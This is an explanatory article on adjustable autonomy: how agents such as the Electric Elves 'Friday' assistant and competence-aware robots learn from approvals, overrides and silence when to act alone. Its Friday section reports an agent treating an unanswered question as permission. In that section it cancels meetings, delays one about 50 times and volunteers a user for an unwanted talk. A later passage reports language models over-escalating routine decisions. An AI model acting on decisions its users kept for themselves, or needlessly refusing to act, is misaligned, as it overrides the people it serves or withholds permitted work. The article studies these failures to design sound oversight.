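# How agents learn from approval, disapproval, overrides and silence when to act on their own

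## The decision to act or ask, and the signals that inform it

Adjustable autonomy is the practice of letting a software agent or robot do some things by itself, ask before doing others and leave the rest to a person, with the boundaries moving as experience accumulates. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early example, LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

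Suppose a colleague writes "could we talk on Thursday at two?" An assistant can learn whether entering the meeting in the user's calendar is the best response, as opposed to proposing another time or leaving the message alone. It can separately learn whether to enter the meeting without asking. Entering the meeting may be the best response even when the assistant should ask first. For example, a user may want to see every appointment with her director before it is entered, no matter how well the assistant predicts her answer.

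*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the first design of Friday, an office assistant from around 2000. Friday asked its user which action they preferred, and then whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. It learned a separate decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules, from each set of answers. The permission tree determined whether Friday carried out the action that the preference tree had picked.

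Machine learning usually deals with finding the best action, while adjustable autonomy deals with whether an agent may take that action without asking. The agent has little besides people's reactions from which to learn whether it has permission. The person whose reactions it learns from is its supervisor, who may be a user, an operator, a driver or a trainer.

### Four levels and four signals

An autonomy level is the amount of human involvement that an action requires. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) defines four levels in a planning model for delivery robots and self-driving cars, and they also fit the calendar. When an action is *done by the person*, the supervisor enters the meeting. When it is *approved beforehand*, the assistant proposes the entry and waits for a yes. When it is *supervised*, the assistant makes the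 entry while the supervisor watches, ready to step in. When it is *unsupervised*, the assistant makes the entry with nobody watching.

The supervisor gives the agent four kinds of signals. Approval allows an action the agent has proposed, and disapproval prevents it. An override stops, corrects or takes over an action already under way. Silence is the absence of any reaction, because the supervisor is satisfied, inattentive or away.

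| Autonomy level | What happens | Signals the agent can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Done by the person | The supervisor acts | None |
| Approved beforehand | The agent proposes and waits | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervised | The agent acts, the supervisor watches | Override, silence |
| Unsupervised | The agent acts, nobody watches | None |

An agent at the unsupervised level gets no reactions except complaints that arrive afterwards, so the decision to put an action at that level has to be based on those complaints or on what happened at other levels. An assistant whose user does the work by hand gets no reactions either, but it can observe what the user does. LookOut, for example, labeled a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar soon enough after reading it. This was evidence of what users did with such messages, but not of whether they would have minded LookOut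 doing it for them.

The table simplifies what happens in practice. In the model of Basich and colleagues, a request for approval always gets an answer. But users of Friday sometimes gave none, so silence can also occur at the approved-beforehand level.

Here, a level of autonomy applies to one action in one situation, so the same robot might cross an empty road alone but ask before crossing a busy one. Other scales grade the whole system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, defines five levels named after the user's role, from the operator, who starts or approves each action, to the observer, who has activity logs and an emergency off switch. Such a scale is useful for comparing products but too coarse for learning from reactions, because a supervisor who approves adding one calendar entry has given no opinion on deleting all of them.

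### When a question is worth its cost

Asking takes the supervisor's time whether or not anything was wrong. Acting unasked costs nothing if the action is right and something if it is wrong. So the agent should act unasked when

chance of error × cost of an error < cost of asking.

Suppose a supervisor needs half a minute to read and answer an assistant's question about a calendar entry, but loses 60 minutes travelling to a meeting nobody else attends if the entry is wrong. The break-even chance of error is 0.5 ÷ 60, or 1 in 120. The assistant should act alone only when its chance of error is lower than that, so it must be more than about 99.2% sure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the same rule as a confidence threshold of 1 − (loss from asking ÷ loss from an error). They prove that no other threshold does as well on average, provided the agent's confidence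 matches its real accuracy.

For software assistants the rule goes back to Horvitz, whose version is more general. He gave a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to each combination of what the assistant does and whether the user really wants the service. If *p* is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utility of acting is

*p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted).

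The expected utilities of asking and doing nothing are also straight lines when plotted against *p*, and the assistant should pick the option whose line is highest. Typically, the lines cross so that the assistant should do nothing when *p* is low, ask when it is in the middle, and act when it is high. Suppose we keep the earlier figures of half a minute for a question and 60 minutes for a wrong action, and a user whose assistant does nothing needs two minutes to enter a wanted meeting herself. Doing nothing then takes 2*p* minutes of her time on average, which is more than the half minute for a question once *p* passes 25%. The assistant should therefore ask when *p* is between 25% and 99.2%.

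The utilities depend on the user's circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted calendar window is worse for a user deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, while a user in a hurry loses more from inaction, which lowers it. LookOut let users set the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Researchers have since applied the same approach to agents built on language models. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent calculates the expected gain from a candidate question and asks only if the gain outweighs the user's time and effort.

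The calendar figures above assume that asking catches every error. If the supervisor would approve half of the wrong entries, asking prevents only half of the damage, and the break-even point moves from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60. Each wrong entry still does as much damage, so the agent should be just as careful to avoid them, but asking is less useful for that.

Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers a related case, in which the agent can hand its task to a stronger model that is right with probability *q*. When the agent has finished its work and must either answer or hand over, it should hand over if its confidence is below *q* − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error). If *q* is 100%, this reduces to the basic rule. Lowering *q* to 99% raises the break-even error rate in the calendar example to about 1 in 55. People facing a stream of requests can be much less reliable than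 that. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in a coding agent's permission prompts, the questions that software requires before certain kinds of action.

The half minute is a simplification. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts separately the interruption when a question arrives, the time to answer it, and the delay while the task waits. It studies several agents that share one person, such as a procurement manager whose agents each handle a purchase. An agent that lacks a detail can search old records for it, get on with other parts of the job, or ask. Each agent needs to consider more than its own chance of error, because a question it could have settled by searching may hold up another agent's question that only the manager can answer. The paper proves that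 no ranking of questions computed agent by agent is optimal. It also finds that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the answer may arrive while it works. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that took account of how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced the total burden by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

Language models do not necessarily follow anything like the cost rule by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models, none a current flagship, decisions drawn from real records such as hotel bookings and loan applications. Each decision came with the accuracy of a simple statistical predictor, and the model could either go ahead with its own answer or pass the decision to a human. The researchers estimated the predictor accuracy at which each model would pass half of its decisions to a human. It was 53% for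 GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models, the fitted line put it above 100%, meaning that they would pass more than half of their decisions to a human even with a perfect predictor.

Some of this is easy to fix. The researchers told the model Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as asking, which means it should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. That did little until they also switched on its extended reasoning, which raised its share of correct act-or-ask choices to 79%, from 62% at the start. Training on worked examples of this calculation raised the share to nearly 100%, but the examples relied on an accuracy figure in the prompt, and the share fell to about 84% when the researchers removed it. So the model can be taught the calculation, but estimating the chance of error is harder.

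### How many approvals make a record

An assistant at the approved-beforehand level can try to estimate that chance from its supervisor's answers. If she says yes every time, how many approvals does it need before it can conclude that its errors are rarer than 1 in 120?

If the true refusal rate is *r*, the chance of *n* approvals in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Beyond about 30 cases, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975.

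After ten approvals and no refusals, the refusal rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After fifty, it could still be nearly 6%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 120 takes about 360 approvals without a refusal. At half a minute each, they take three hours of the supervisor's time, as much as three wrong entries would have taken. At three meetings a working day, collecting them takes almost half a year. If she refuses once along the way, the number of responses needed rises to about 570.

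Even then, the bound holds only if the answers are careful, the cases are independent and the actions are of the same kind. Careful answers matter because the assistant counts refusals, which match its errors only when the supervisor reads what she approves. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about medicine, that one should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a report of none. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which describes a scheme for promoting agents skill by skill as their correction rate falls, acknowledges that a low rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking.

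Forty approvals of the same weekly team meeting are closer to one case than to forty, because they aren't independent. Approvals of meetings with colleagues are also weak evidence about invitations from strangers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without carrying evidence over from one class to another. This is safe but slow, since an agent that handles five kinds of meeting would need 360 approvals for each, or 1,800 in total. An agent that relies on fewer has to assume that some of its situations are alike, and it may be wrong about which.

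If a mistake wastes 1,000 hours, where the calendar error wasted one, the break-even rate is 1 in 120,000 and the agent needs about 360,000 approvals in a row, more than any supervisor will give. Such an action stays at the approved-beforehand level unless other evidence, such as extensive testing, supports it or someone finds a way to make the mistake easy to undo.

### What a single signal is worth

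Counting approvals gives each one the same weight. An agent can instead weight each signal by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the action was right than if it was wrong. If a supervisor approves 99% of right entries and 10% of wrong ones, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 9.9.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds before a signal by the ratio to give the odds after it. An assistant that puts the odds of an entry being right at 9 to 1 moves to about 89 to 1 after that supervisor's yes. Her no has a ratio of 1/90 and lowers the odds to 1 to 10. If another supervisor approves 99% of right entries and 90% of wrong ones, his yes has a ratio of 1.1 and raises the same 9 to 1 odds only to 9.9 to 1.

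The likelihood ratios of successive signals can be multiplied together if the signals are independent of each other given whether the action was right. Shaikh, who updates a model's confidence in its own answer this way, calls that assumption an idealisation. He also insists on learning the ratios from cases with known outcomes, because a signal can look reassuring but carry little information. This is difficult for an agent with a supervisor, because it often never finds out whether an approved action was a mistake.

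The value of silence as evidence depends most of all on circumstances that the agent may be unable to see. Suppose a supervisor who is watching overrides 80% of wrong entries and 2% of right ones. Her silence is then 4.9 times as likely after a right entry (98%) as after a wrong one (20%), which makes it respectable evidence that the entry was right. If she watches only one time in ten, and the agent cannot tell when, the ratio drops to about 1.08. It then takes about twenty silences to provide as much evidence as one from a supervisor who is known to be watching.

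## Electric Elves: office assistants that treated no answer as permission

Users of the office assistant Friday sometimes left its questions unanswered. An early version waited indefinitely for a reply, so its designers made it act on its own if none came within five minutes. Friday was part of Electric Elves, which a research group at the University of Southern California built for its own use and ran day and night from June 2000. Each member of the group had a Friday, which used her calendar, her computer activity and sometimes a GPS receiver attached to a Palm handheld to estimate where she was. If she seemed likely to be late for a meeting, Friday could delay it, cancel it, or tell the other attendees' Fridays whether she would attend. It could also volunteer her for a talk and order her lunch.

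### Two decision trees and one dialogue box

*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes the first design as it stood that March. If a user was still in her office when a meeting across campus was about to start, Friday first ran its preference tree to pick an action, such as a five-minute delay. This tree used eleven attributes of the situation, including the number of attendees and the user's seniority and current location. Friday then ran its permission tree on twelve attributes, including the action it had just picked. If the result was yes, Friday carried out the action. If it was no, Friday opened a dialogue box that explained the problem and listed the possible actions. The user could also set a tick-box at the bottom for whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations.

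The user's answers became training examples for the two decision trees. C4.5, a standard program, built both by finding the attribute that best separated the past answers, splitting the examples on it, and repeating this within each group. Friday applied the new rules immediately.

Five people tried this version for two weeks, and the paper gives results for two of them. For the first, Friday made no more errors after about ten meetings, and he let it make all such decisions alone. The second tended to choose something different for each meeting, so Friday kept guessing wrong, and he gave it no autonomy. Both responses were reasonable, but the first user had little data to go on. He had supplied 20 examples, so Friday had made about ten correct predictions in a row, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

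The tick-box gave Friday direct evidence about permission, but the question was vague. A user ticked the box with one meeting in mind and had no way of knowing which other meetings C4.5 would classify as "like this". Even if each of the twelve attributes had only two possible values, there would be 4,096 different situations, and the tree had to cover all of them from 20 answers.

### Five minutes of silence

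At first, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. When a user wanted to make a decision herself but was out of reach, her colleagues would sit in the meeting room with no word from her Friday. The designers therefore had Friday carry out the action its preference tree had selected if the user did not answer within five minutes.

Scerri and colleagues report in their 2002 article that this helped, but that continuous use then led to some dramatic failures. In one, Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from a few training examples. In another, it cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out and it had to choose. In a third, it delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. Friday was applying a learned rule correctly, but it treated each delay as a new decision,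 and the rule didn't account for the nuisance to the other attendees.

In the fourth failure, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk that he did not want to give. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2002) explain in *Electric Elves* that C4.5 had derived a wrong rule from a few examples. The rule alone would have done no harm, because Friday asked Tambe before acting, but he did not answer in time, so Friday followed it.

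Such timeouts must have been common. The group estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer a dialogue box at their workstation, an hour to answer on a Palm, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If replies arrive at random with a mean of *m* minutes, the chance that none has come after five minutes is e^(−5/*m*), so the shares of these questions that time out are 37%, 92% and 99.8%, respectively. An agent required to ask first about a talk would therefore almost always act without an answer five minutes later.

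The limit also applied in the wrong cases. Friday asked only when the permission tree indicated that the user wanted to decide, so the limit let Friday make the decisions that users had tried to keep for themselves.

Silence also did not make the action any more likely to be right. How soon a user answered depended mostly on where she was, so silence was about as probable after a bad proposal as after a good one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). If the odds that cancelling was right were 3 to 1 when Friday asked, they were still 3 to 1 after five minutes of silence. People who train agents sometimes use silence to mean something, but a user can't do that if she hasn't seen the question. The only change after five minutes was that other people had waited longer. That can be a good reason to act, depending on how many people are waiting and how much damage a wrong action would do.

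### Planning for no answer

The second design weighed these consequences explicitly. Horvitz's rule for acting or asking assumes that the user answers promptly, so the agent chooses only once. Scerri and colleagues replaced that single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets who may decide and for how long. In their notation, A means the agent decides alone, H means it asks the user and waits indefinitely, and H(5)A means it asks, waits five minutes and then decides alone. Whenever Friday's first design asked a question, it followed H at first and later H(5)A, no matter what was at stake.

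The expected utility of asking with a time limit *T* is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(user) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*Q*(agent) − *W*(*T*)].

*Q* is the expected quality of a decision, which averages the utility of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. *P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that none has arrived by the time limit. *W*(*t*) is the cost to the team of having waited until *t*. The first term covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where the agent has to decide after all. (The full version lets the qualities change over time, since a user can better judge whether she will be late as the meeting approaches.)

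Suppose five colleagues are waiting and the user takes ten minutes on average to answer. Waiting for her answer then takes up 50 minutes of their combined time on average. If Friday's own decision would lose the group 90 minutes more than hers, asking and waiting as long as necessary saves 40 minutes on average. With a five-minute limit, she answers in time in only 39% of cases, and the average saving falls to about 16 minutes. If Friday's decision would lose the group only 30 minutes more than hers, asking wastes more time than it saves, so Friday should act at once. The five-minute limit is second best in both cases.

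No other limit would be best either. As long as each minute of delay does the same harm and an answer is equally likely to come in any minute, Friday faces the same choice after five minutes of silence as it did at the start. So if Friday was right to ask, it should keep waiting. A limit makes sense only if something changes during the wait. For example, delay may become more harmful, or a long silence may suggest that the user is out of reach.

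For meetings, the group assumed that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. The table gives some of the utilities they calculated, in arbitrary units. D stands for delaying the meeting. The user participates actively in the small meetings and passively in the large ones.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
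| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, in her office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses under H come from the exponential formula and are not realistic estimates of harm. Comparing A with HA is more informative. Asking before deciding nearly triples the utility when the user is in her office before a small meeting, but adds nothing when she is away from the department before a large one.

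Delaying the meeting buys time for an answer. If Friday postpones a meeting by *d* minutes at time *s*, and a decision finally comes at time *t*, the total cost is

*W*(*s*) + [*W*(*t* − *d*) − *W*(*s* − *d*)] + the cost of the delay itself.

The delay postpones the harm from waiting by *d* minutes but disrupts everyone's schedule. Suppose Friday announces a 15-minute delay just before a meeting starts. If its user takes ten minutes on average to answer, she has a 78% chance of answering before the new starting time. If she takes an hour on average, the chance is only 22%, and the disruption will probably achieve nothing. If she usually answers within a minute, the delay was hardly needed. So delays are most useful when the chance of a prompt answer is neither very low nor very high.

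Friday used a Markov decision process to choose among strategies as circumstances changed. This model lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the rewards, so that standard algorithms can compute the best action for every state. Friday's model had 2,800 states for each meeting, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location and whether she had answered. The rewards reflected the value of the meeting with and without the user, the time others spent waiting, and penalties for rescheduling and for contacting the user on a given device. A fourth delay of the same meeting carried an infinite penalty, so a series of 50 delays could not happen again.

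In one resulting policy that Chalupsky and colleagues describe, Friday asks the user what to do if she has not arrived five minutes before the meeting. If she does not answer, it keeps waiting until five minutes after the starting time, then delays the meeting by 15 minutes. Friday thus acts without an answer, but it takes a minor action that leaves the main decision open. It asks before cancelling because the model gives a wrong cancellation a large penalty.

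Friday could therefore delay meetings unsupervised, while cancellations stayed at the approved-beforehand level of autonomy. In four of the six situations that Scerri and colleagues analysed, the computed policy was to delay the meeting twice before asking the user. Their simpler formula had not predicted this. In the model, the delays were worthwhile because they gave Friday time to learn more about where its user was.

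### Seven months of use

About ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000. Scerri and colleagues count nearly 700 monitored meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays itself. Chalupsky and colleagues, who cover the same months, count 1,128 monitored meetings. Friday rescheduled 230 of them and people rescheduled 55. The two papers must have counted differently, but both found that Friday often acted alone and that people still stepped in regularly.

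According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated any of the four failures. The remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Group members sent each other very few emails about being late, because their Fridays handled it.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The users included the people who had built the system, and the papers don't report how many of Friday's decisions its users thought wrong. Even if none of the 230 automatic changes was a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence. The replacement also dropped the fixed time limit, added a penalty for cancelling and capped delays all at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

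Some users also adapted to Friday, preferring to arrive a minute or two early in case it decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Arriving early gives Friday fewer chances to make that mistake, so its record makes its judgement look better than it is.

A fixed strategy, HA, did work well for one kind of decision. Friday agents held auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and members bid according to whether they were able and willing to speak. An agent then had to decide when to stop waiting for bids, or for the team leader to pick someone, and assign the talk itself. Waiting did the same harm each time and bids came in at a fairly steady pace, so the designers could replace the whole planning model with three lines of code. In a replay of three auctions, the short program closed the bidding within a few hours of when the full model did.

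The group also tested whether longer strategies would be useful elsewhere. They generated random cases with 3 to 25 people or agents who could make the decision, and found that in 70% of them the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable person and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, it was usually best to give that person a short time to decide and then take the decision back.

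All these calculations treat each decision in isolation, but a user with ten open questions will probably take longer to answer each one. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, later used transfer-of-control strategies in a setting where this problem is more severe, with many drones and only a few people. A piece of software carried each decision around the group until it got human input or decided by itself.

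### Limits that users set themselves

Users sometimes wanted to make sure certain decisions came to them, so the second design let them write constraints that forbade or required an action or a situation. Some users forbade their Fridays from moving meetings to lunchtime. A user could also require Friday to hand her the decision five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the others whether she was coming.

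Friday's planner first avoided whatever the user had forbidden, then met as many of the user's requirements as it could, and only then maximised expected utility. No amount of saved time could therefore outweigh a prohibition. The planner also worked backwards from forbidden situations, ruling out any action that had any chance of leading to one. Scerri and colleagues prove that the resulting plan has zero probability of breaking a prohibition, if any plan from the starting state can achieve this. The proof does not cover events that the model leaves out.

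Friday could instead have learned these limits from experience, but the paper argues that this might take an arbitrarily large number of interactions, during which Friday would be acting without knowledge that the user already had. In the earlier calendar example, it took about 360 approvals in a row to justify a single kind of action. But a user can tell Friday in one sentence never to cancel meetings with her director, and the rule applies from the first day.

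But users have to think of a rule before they need it. The researchers found only ten different constraints when they combined those of all the users, and no single user was able or willing to write that many. Together, these eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version they tested and reduced the average number of actions available in each remaining state from 3.3 to 2.5. The costs and probabilities in the model therefore still determined most of what Friday did.

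Constraints can also bring back the original problem. A user who always makes the decision herself when she is in her office at the start of a meeting might forbid Friday to do anything but ask her in that situation. If she doesn't answer, Friday has no other option while the rule applies.

### What Friday no longer learned

In the second design, the user's answer settled only the decision at hand, whereas every answer in the first had also changed what Friday would do next time. The model treated whatever the user chose as correct, and the tick-box for future cases no longer had a role. Chalupsky and colleagues say that Friday still learned some probabilities, such as how likely its user was to arrive on time, and that they planned to add more learning to suit it to individual users. But the designers set the costs by hand. If a user rejected the same kind of delay twenty times, Friday would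 not learn that she disliked delays more than its designers had assumed.

Scerri and colleagues varied three of the penalties in Friday's decision model and found that small changes around the values in use made little difference to its behaviour. Larger changes sometimes had surprising effects. As the penalty for rescheduling rose, Friday at first asked in more situations and then in fewer. When the penalty was low, it could safely delay a meeting without asking, and when the penalty was very high, it could be confident that a delay was wrong. It needed the user's input most at values in between. A user who thought Friday asked too often could therefore be right and still not know whether the assumed penalty was too high or too low.

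In the trial of the first design, one of the two users gave Friday full autonomy and the other gave it none. They could express that difference with the tick-box alone. With the second design's shared costs, they would have had to write constraints.

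## Competence-aware systems: a planner that predicts its supervisor's reactions

Friday's second design planned around how soon its user would answer, but it did not learn what she was likely to answer. The competence-aware system, which Basich and colleagues proposed in 2020, assumes that answers come at once and learns from each reaction how likely its supervisor is to approve, refuse, override or stay silent in similar cases. A planner then uses these probabilities to choose both an action and the autonomy level at which to carry it out. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence*) revises the model and adds fuller proofs and new simulations.

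### Three models in one plan

Like Friday's, the planner is a Markov decision process. It combines a domain model, an autonomy model and a feedback model.

The domain model describes the agent's surroundings. It lists the possible states and actions, the cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, and the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that this leads to state *s*′. For a delivery robot, one state might be standing in front of a closed door on the second floor. The agent has to get from a start state to a goal, such as the right office, at the lowest expected total cost.

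The autonomy model contains the autonomy levels and the autonomy profile, which lists the levels the agent may use for each situation and action. Some limits in the profile are permanent, such as a law against self-driving near schools, while others are tentative and the supervisor can lift them later. Each level can also have its own drawback, such as the time a car spends waiting for a remote operator.

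In the feedback model, the feedback profile λ gives the probability of each signal for a given state, action and level. Another function, τ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), gives the probability that the supervisor will bring the agent to state *s*′ if she takes control. The agent initially knows neither and estimates both from experience. As with Friday, the designers set the cost of the supervisor's time by hand, and the agent doesn't learn it from her answers.

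The combined planner pairs each state with the level that the agent last used, and each action with the level at which to carry it out. A robot with 1,000 states, five actions and four levels therefore plans over 4,000 combined states and 20 combined actions. The last level matters because a supervisor who is already watching may react differently from one whom the robot has to interrupt. The probability of reaching state *s*′ depends on the chosen level:

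| Autonomy level | Probability of reaching *s*′ |
|---|---|
| Done by the person | τ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) |
| Approved beforehand | λ(approval) × *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + λ(disapproval) × [*s* = *s*′] |
| Supervised | λ(silence) × *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + λ(override) × τ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) |
| Unsupervised | *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) |

The bracket [*s* = *s*′] equals 1 if the state is unchanged and 0 otherwise. A robot that gets a refusal therefore stays where it was, and one that gets an override ends up wherever the supervisor takes it. With these probabilities, the planner can work out the expected cost *V* of reaching the goal from each combined state:

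*V*(*s*) = the lowest value, over all permitted pairs of action and level, of [cost of the pair + Σ (probability of *s*′) × *V*(*s*′)].

A refusal leaves the state unchanged, so the state holds no record of it. A planner that treats each answer as independent of earlier ones may then choose to ask again. In one of the journal version's simulations, the penalty is 2 for each question, 3 more for a refusal, and 10 if the supervisor does the job herself. If she says yes half the time, an agent that repeats its question until she agrees will ask twice and be refused once on average. The total penalty is 7, so repeating the question looks better than leaving her the job. Basich and colleagues prevent this by requiring the agent to choose a different action after a refusal. Friday delayed one meeting 50 times for a similar reason.

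### A robot at a door

Suppose the robot has reached a closed door. If the supervisor opens it, the cost is 10. Asking her costs 2, plus 1 for the robot to open the door if she approves, or 10 if she refuses and has to open it herself. Opening the door under supervision costs 1.5 for her attention, plus 1 if she lets the robot finish, or 15 if she overrides it. If she accepts the robot's attempt with probability *q*, the average costs are

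asking: 2 + *q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 12 − 9*q*

supervised action: 1.5 + *q* + 15(1 − *q*) = 16.5 − 14*q*.

| Chance that she accepts | Done by the person | Approved beforehand | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11.1 | 15.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 10 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 10 | 3.45 | 3.2 |

Asking becomes better than leaving the door to her when *q* rises above 2/9, or about 0.22. Supervised action becomes better than asking when *q* rises above 0.9, meaning she objects less than one time in ten. It is 0.5 better than asking when she accepts and 4.5 worse when she doesn't.

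Using the same *q* for both levels is a simplification. The feedback profile keeps a separate probability for each level, because a supervisor may approve of opening a door and then take over when she sees the robot scrape the frame. If she approves 95% of requests but lets only 85% of supervised attempts continue, asking has a cost of 3.45 and supervised action has a cost of 4.6. The robot should then keep asking, although supervised action would have been the better choice if *q* were 95% for both levels.

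Her reactions can also change the robot's route. If a detour around the door costs 6, the robot should ask about the door if she says yes more than two-thirds of the time, and take the detour otherwise.

In this example, unsupervised action has a cost of only 1, for the effort of opening the door, regardless of *q*. The bottom row of the probability table doesn't include her reactions, so overriding supervised attempts doesn't raise the cost of unsupervised ones. That cost would be higher only if the domain model itself predicted costly failures or the designers added a penalty for using that level. Without either, only the autonomy profile stops the robot from opening the door alone.

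### How each signal changes the estimates

The agent stores each signal as a labelled example of the state, action, level and supervisor's reaction. Approvals and disapprovals change its estimates for asking, while overrides and silences change its estimates for supervised action. An override also provides an example for τ, because it shows what the supervisor does once she has control.

The simplest way to turn such examples into probabilities is to count them. Suppose the robot uses a single *q* for both levels and starts with one imaginary yes and one imaginary no for the door. That puts *q* at 50%, so it asks. After eight approvals in a row, *q* reaches 90%, and supervised action is as good as asking. If she refuses once along the way, reaching 90% takes 17 approvals.

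Eight approvals are weak evidence, compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 31%, and the calendar assistant needed about 360. But less is at stake at the door, where the penalty for an override is only 1.5 times the penalty for having the supervisor open it. The robot can move to a higher level of autonomy early because the supervisor is still watching.

The estimates can also go wrong in the other direction. If the first three answers are refusals, the estimate falls to 1 in 5 and the robot leaves the door to her. If she would accept 60% of requests in the long run, this happens 6.4% of the time. Asking would then have an average cost of 6.6, compared with 10 for leaving the door to her, but the robot gets no more answers that could correct its estimate unless something makes it ask again.

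In the journal version's simulations, Basich and colleagues used a random forest instead of separate counts. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it lets reactions to one crossing affect the estimates for similar ones. It needs fewer signals, but it relies on the assumption that the supervisor sees the same similarities.

The feedback profile predicts only which signal the supervisor will give. Unlike a likelihood ratio, it does not depend on whether the action was right. This makes it much easier to learn, because the agent can check each prediction against the supervisor's reaction.

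### Permission to try a new level

An agent has no data about reactions at a level it has never used, so it has to try new levels to find out whether they would work better. Because letting a car experiment freely with unsupervised driving would be dangerous, Basich and colleagues use what they call gated exploration. The agent occasionally picks a random level next to those it already uses. If the autonomy profile doesn't allow that level for the situation and action, the agent asks the supervisor for permission, and the level joins the profile only if she agrees.

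The random choice favours levels with a lower expected cost, because the probability of picking a level is proportional to e^(−expected cost). Suppose the robot may leave the door to the supervisor or ask her, and estimates *q* at 80%. It picks the supervised level 38% of the time, asks 62% of the time and leaves the door to her 0.3% of the time. These figures depend on the unit of cost. With units a tenth the size, the gap between asking and supervised action grows from 0.5 to 5, and the robot picks the supervised level less than 1% of the time. The journal version's simulations add a score between 0 and 1 that rises when the agent passes over a level, and make the probability proportional to e^score. No candidate can then be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another, so the unit matters much less.

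Basich and colleagues prove that if the initial profile contains only levels that the supervisor would allow, it will never contain any others, because a new level can be added only with her permission. The agent therefore stays within what she would accept, but this prevents accidents only to the extent that her judgement is good.

The permission question resembles Friday's tick-box for similar situations, but it has a definite scope. In one of the paper's examples, a car finds that its driver almost never overrides it when it overtakes by day, in clear weather and sparse traffic, so it asks whether it may overtake unsupervised under exactly those conditions. A driver can easily answer that, but she couldn't answer a separate question for every case. In the paper's driving simulation, an intersection can have pedestrians or not, a blocked view or not, and between zero and four other vehicles.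 With five possible manoeuvres, that makes 100 combinations for each intersection and direction of approach. Someone has to group these combinations into questions, and the definition of gated exploration doesn't specify how.

### When learning converges

Basich and colleagues define the system's *competence* for an action in a given state as the lowest-cost level of autonomy, calculated with the supervisor's true reaction probabilities. The system is *level-optimal* if it always acts at that level.

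The main theorem is that a system with gated exploration will converge to level-optimality under certain conditions. As signals accumulate for a situation, their observed proportions approach the true probabilities, by the law of large numbers. Eventually another signal is unlikely to change which level is optimal, so the agent expects almost no benefit from it. The agent then stops exploring and uses the optimal level in its profile. The theorem doesn't cover how many signals this takes or how many mistakes the agent makes meanwhile.

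One assumption is that the supervisor gives the same signal whenever the same case comes up, apart from some noise. Noise alone only slows learning, because the proportion of each signal still settles. But if she goes by something the agent's model leaves out, such as how heavy a door is, her consistent answers will look random to the agent, and it will converge to the best level of autonomy for an average door. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, acknowledge that convergence does not show how good the resulting competence is.

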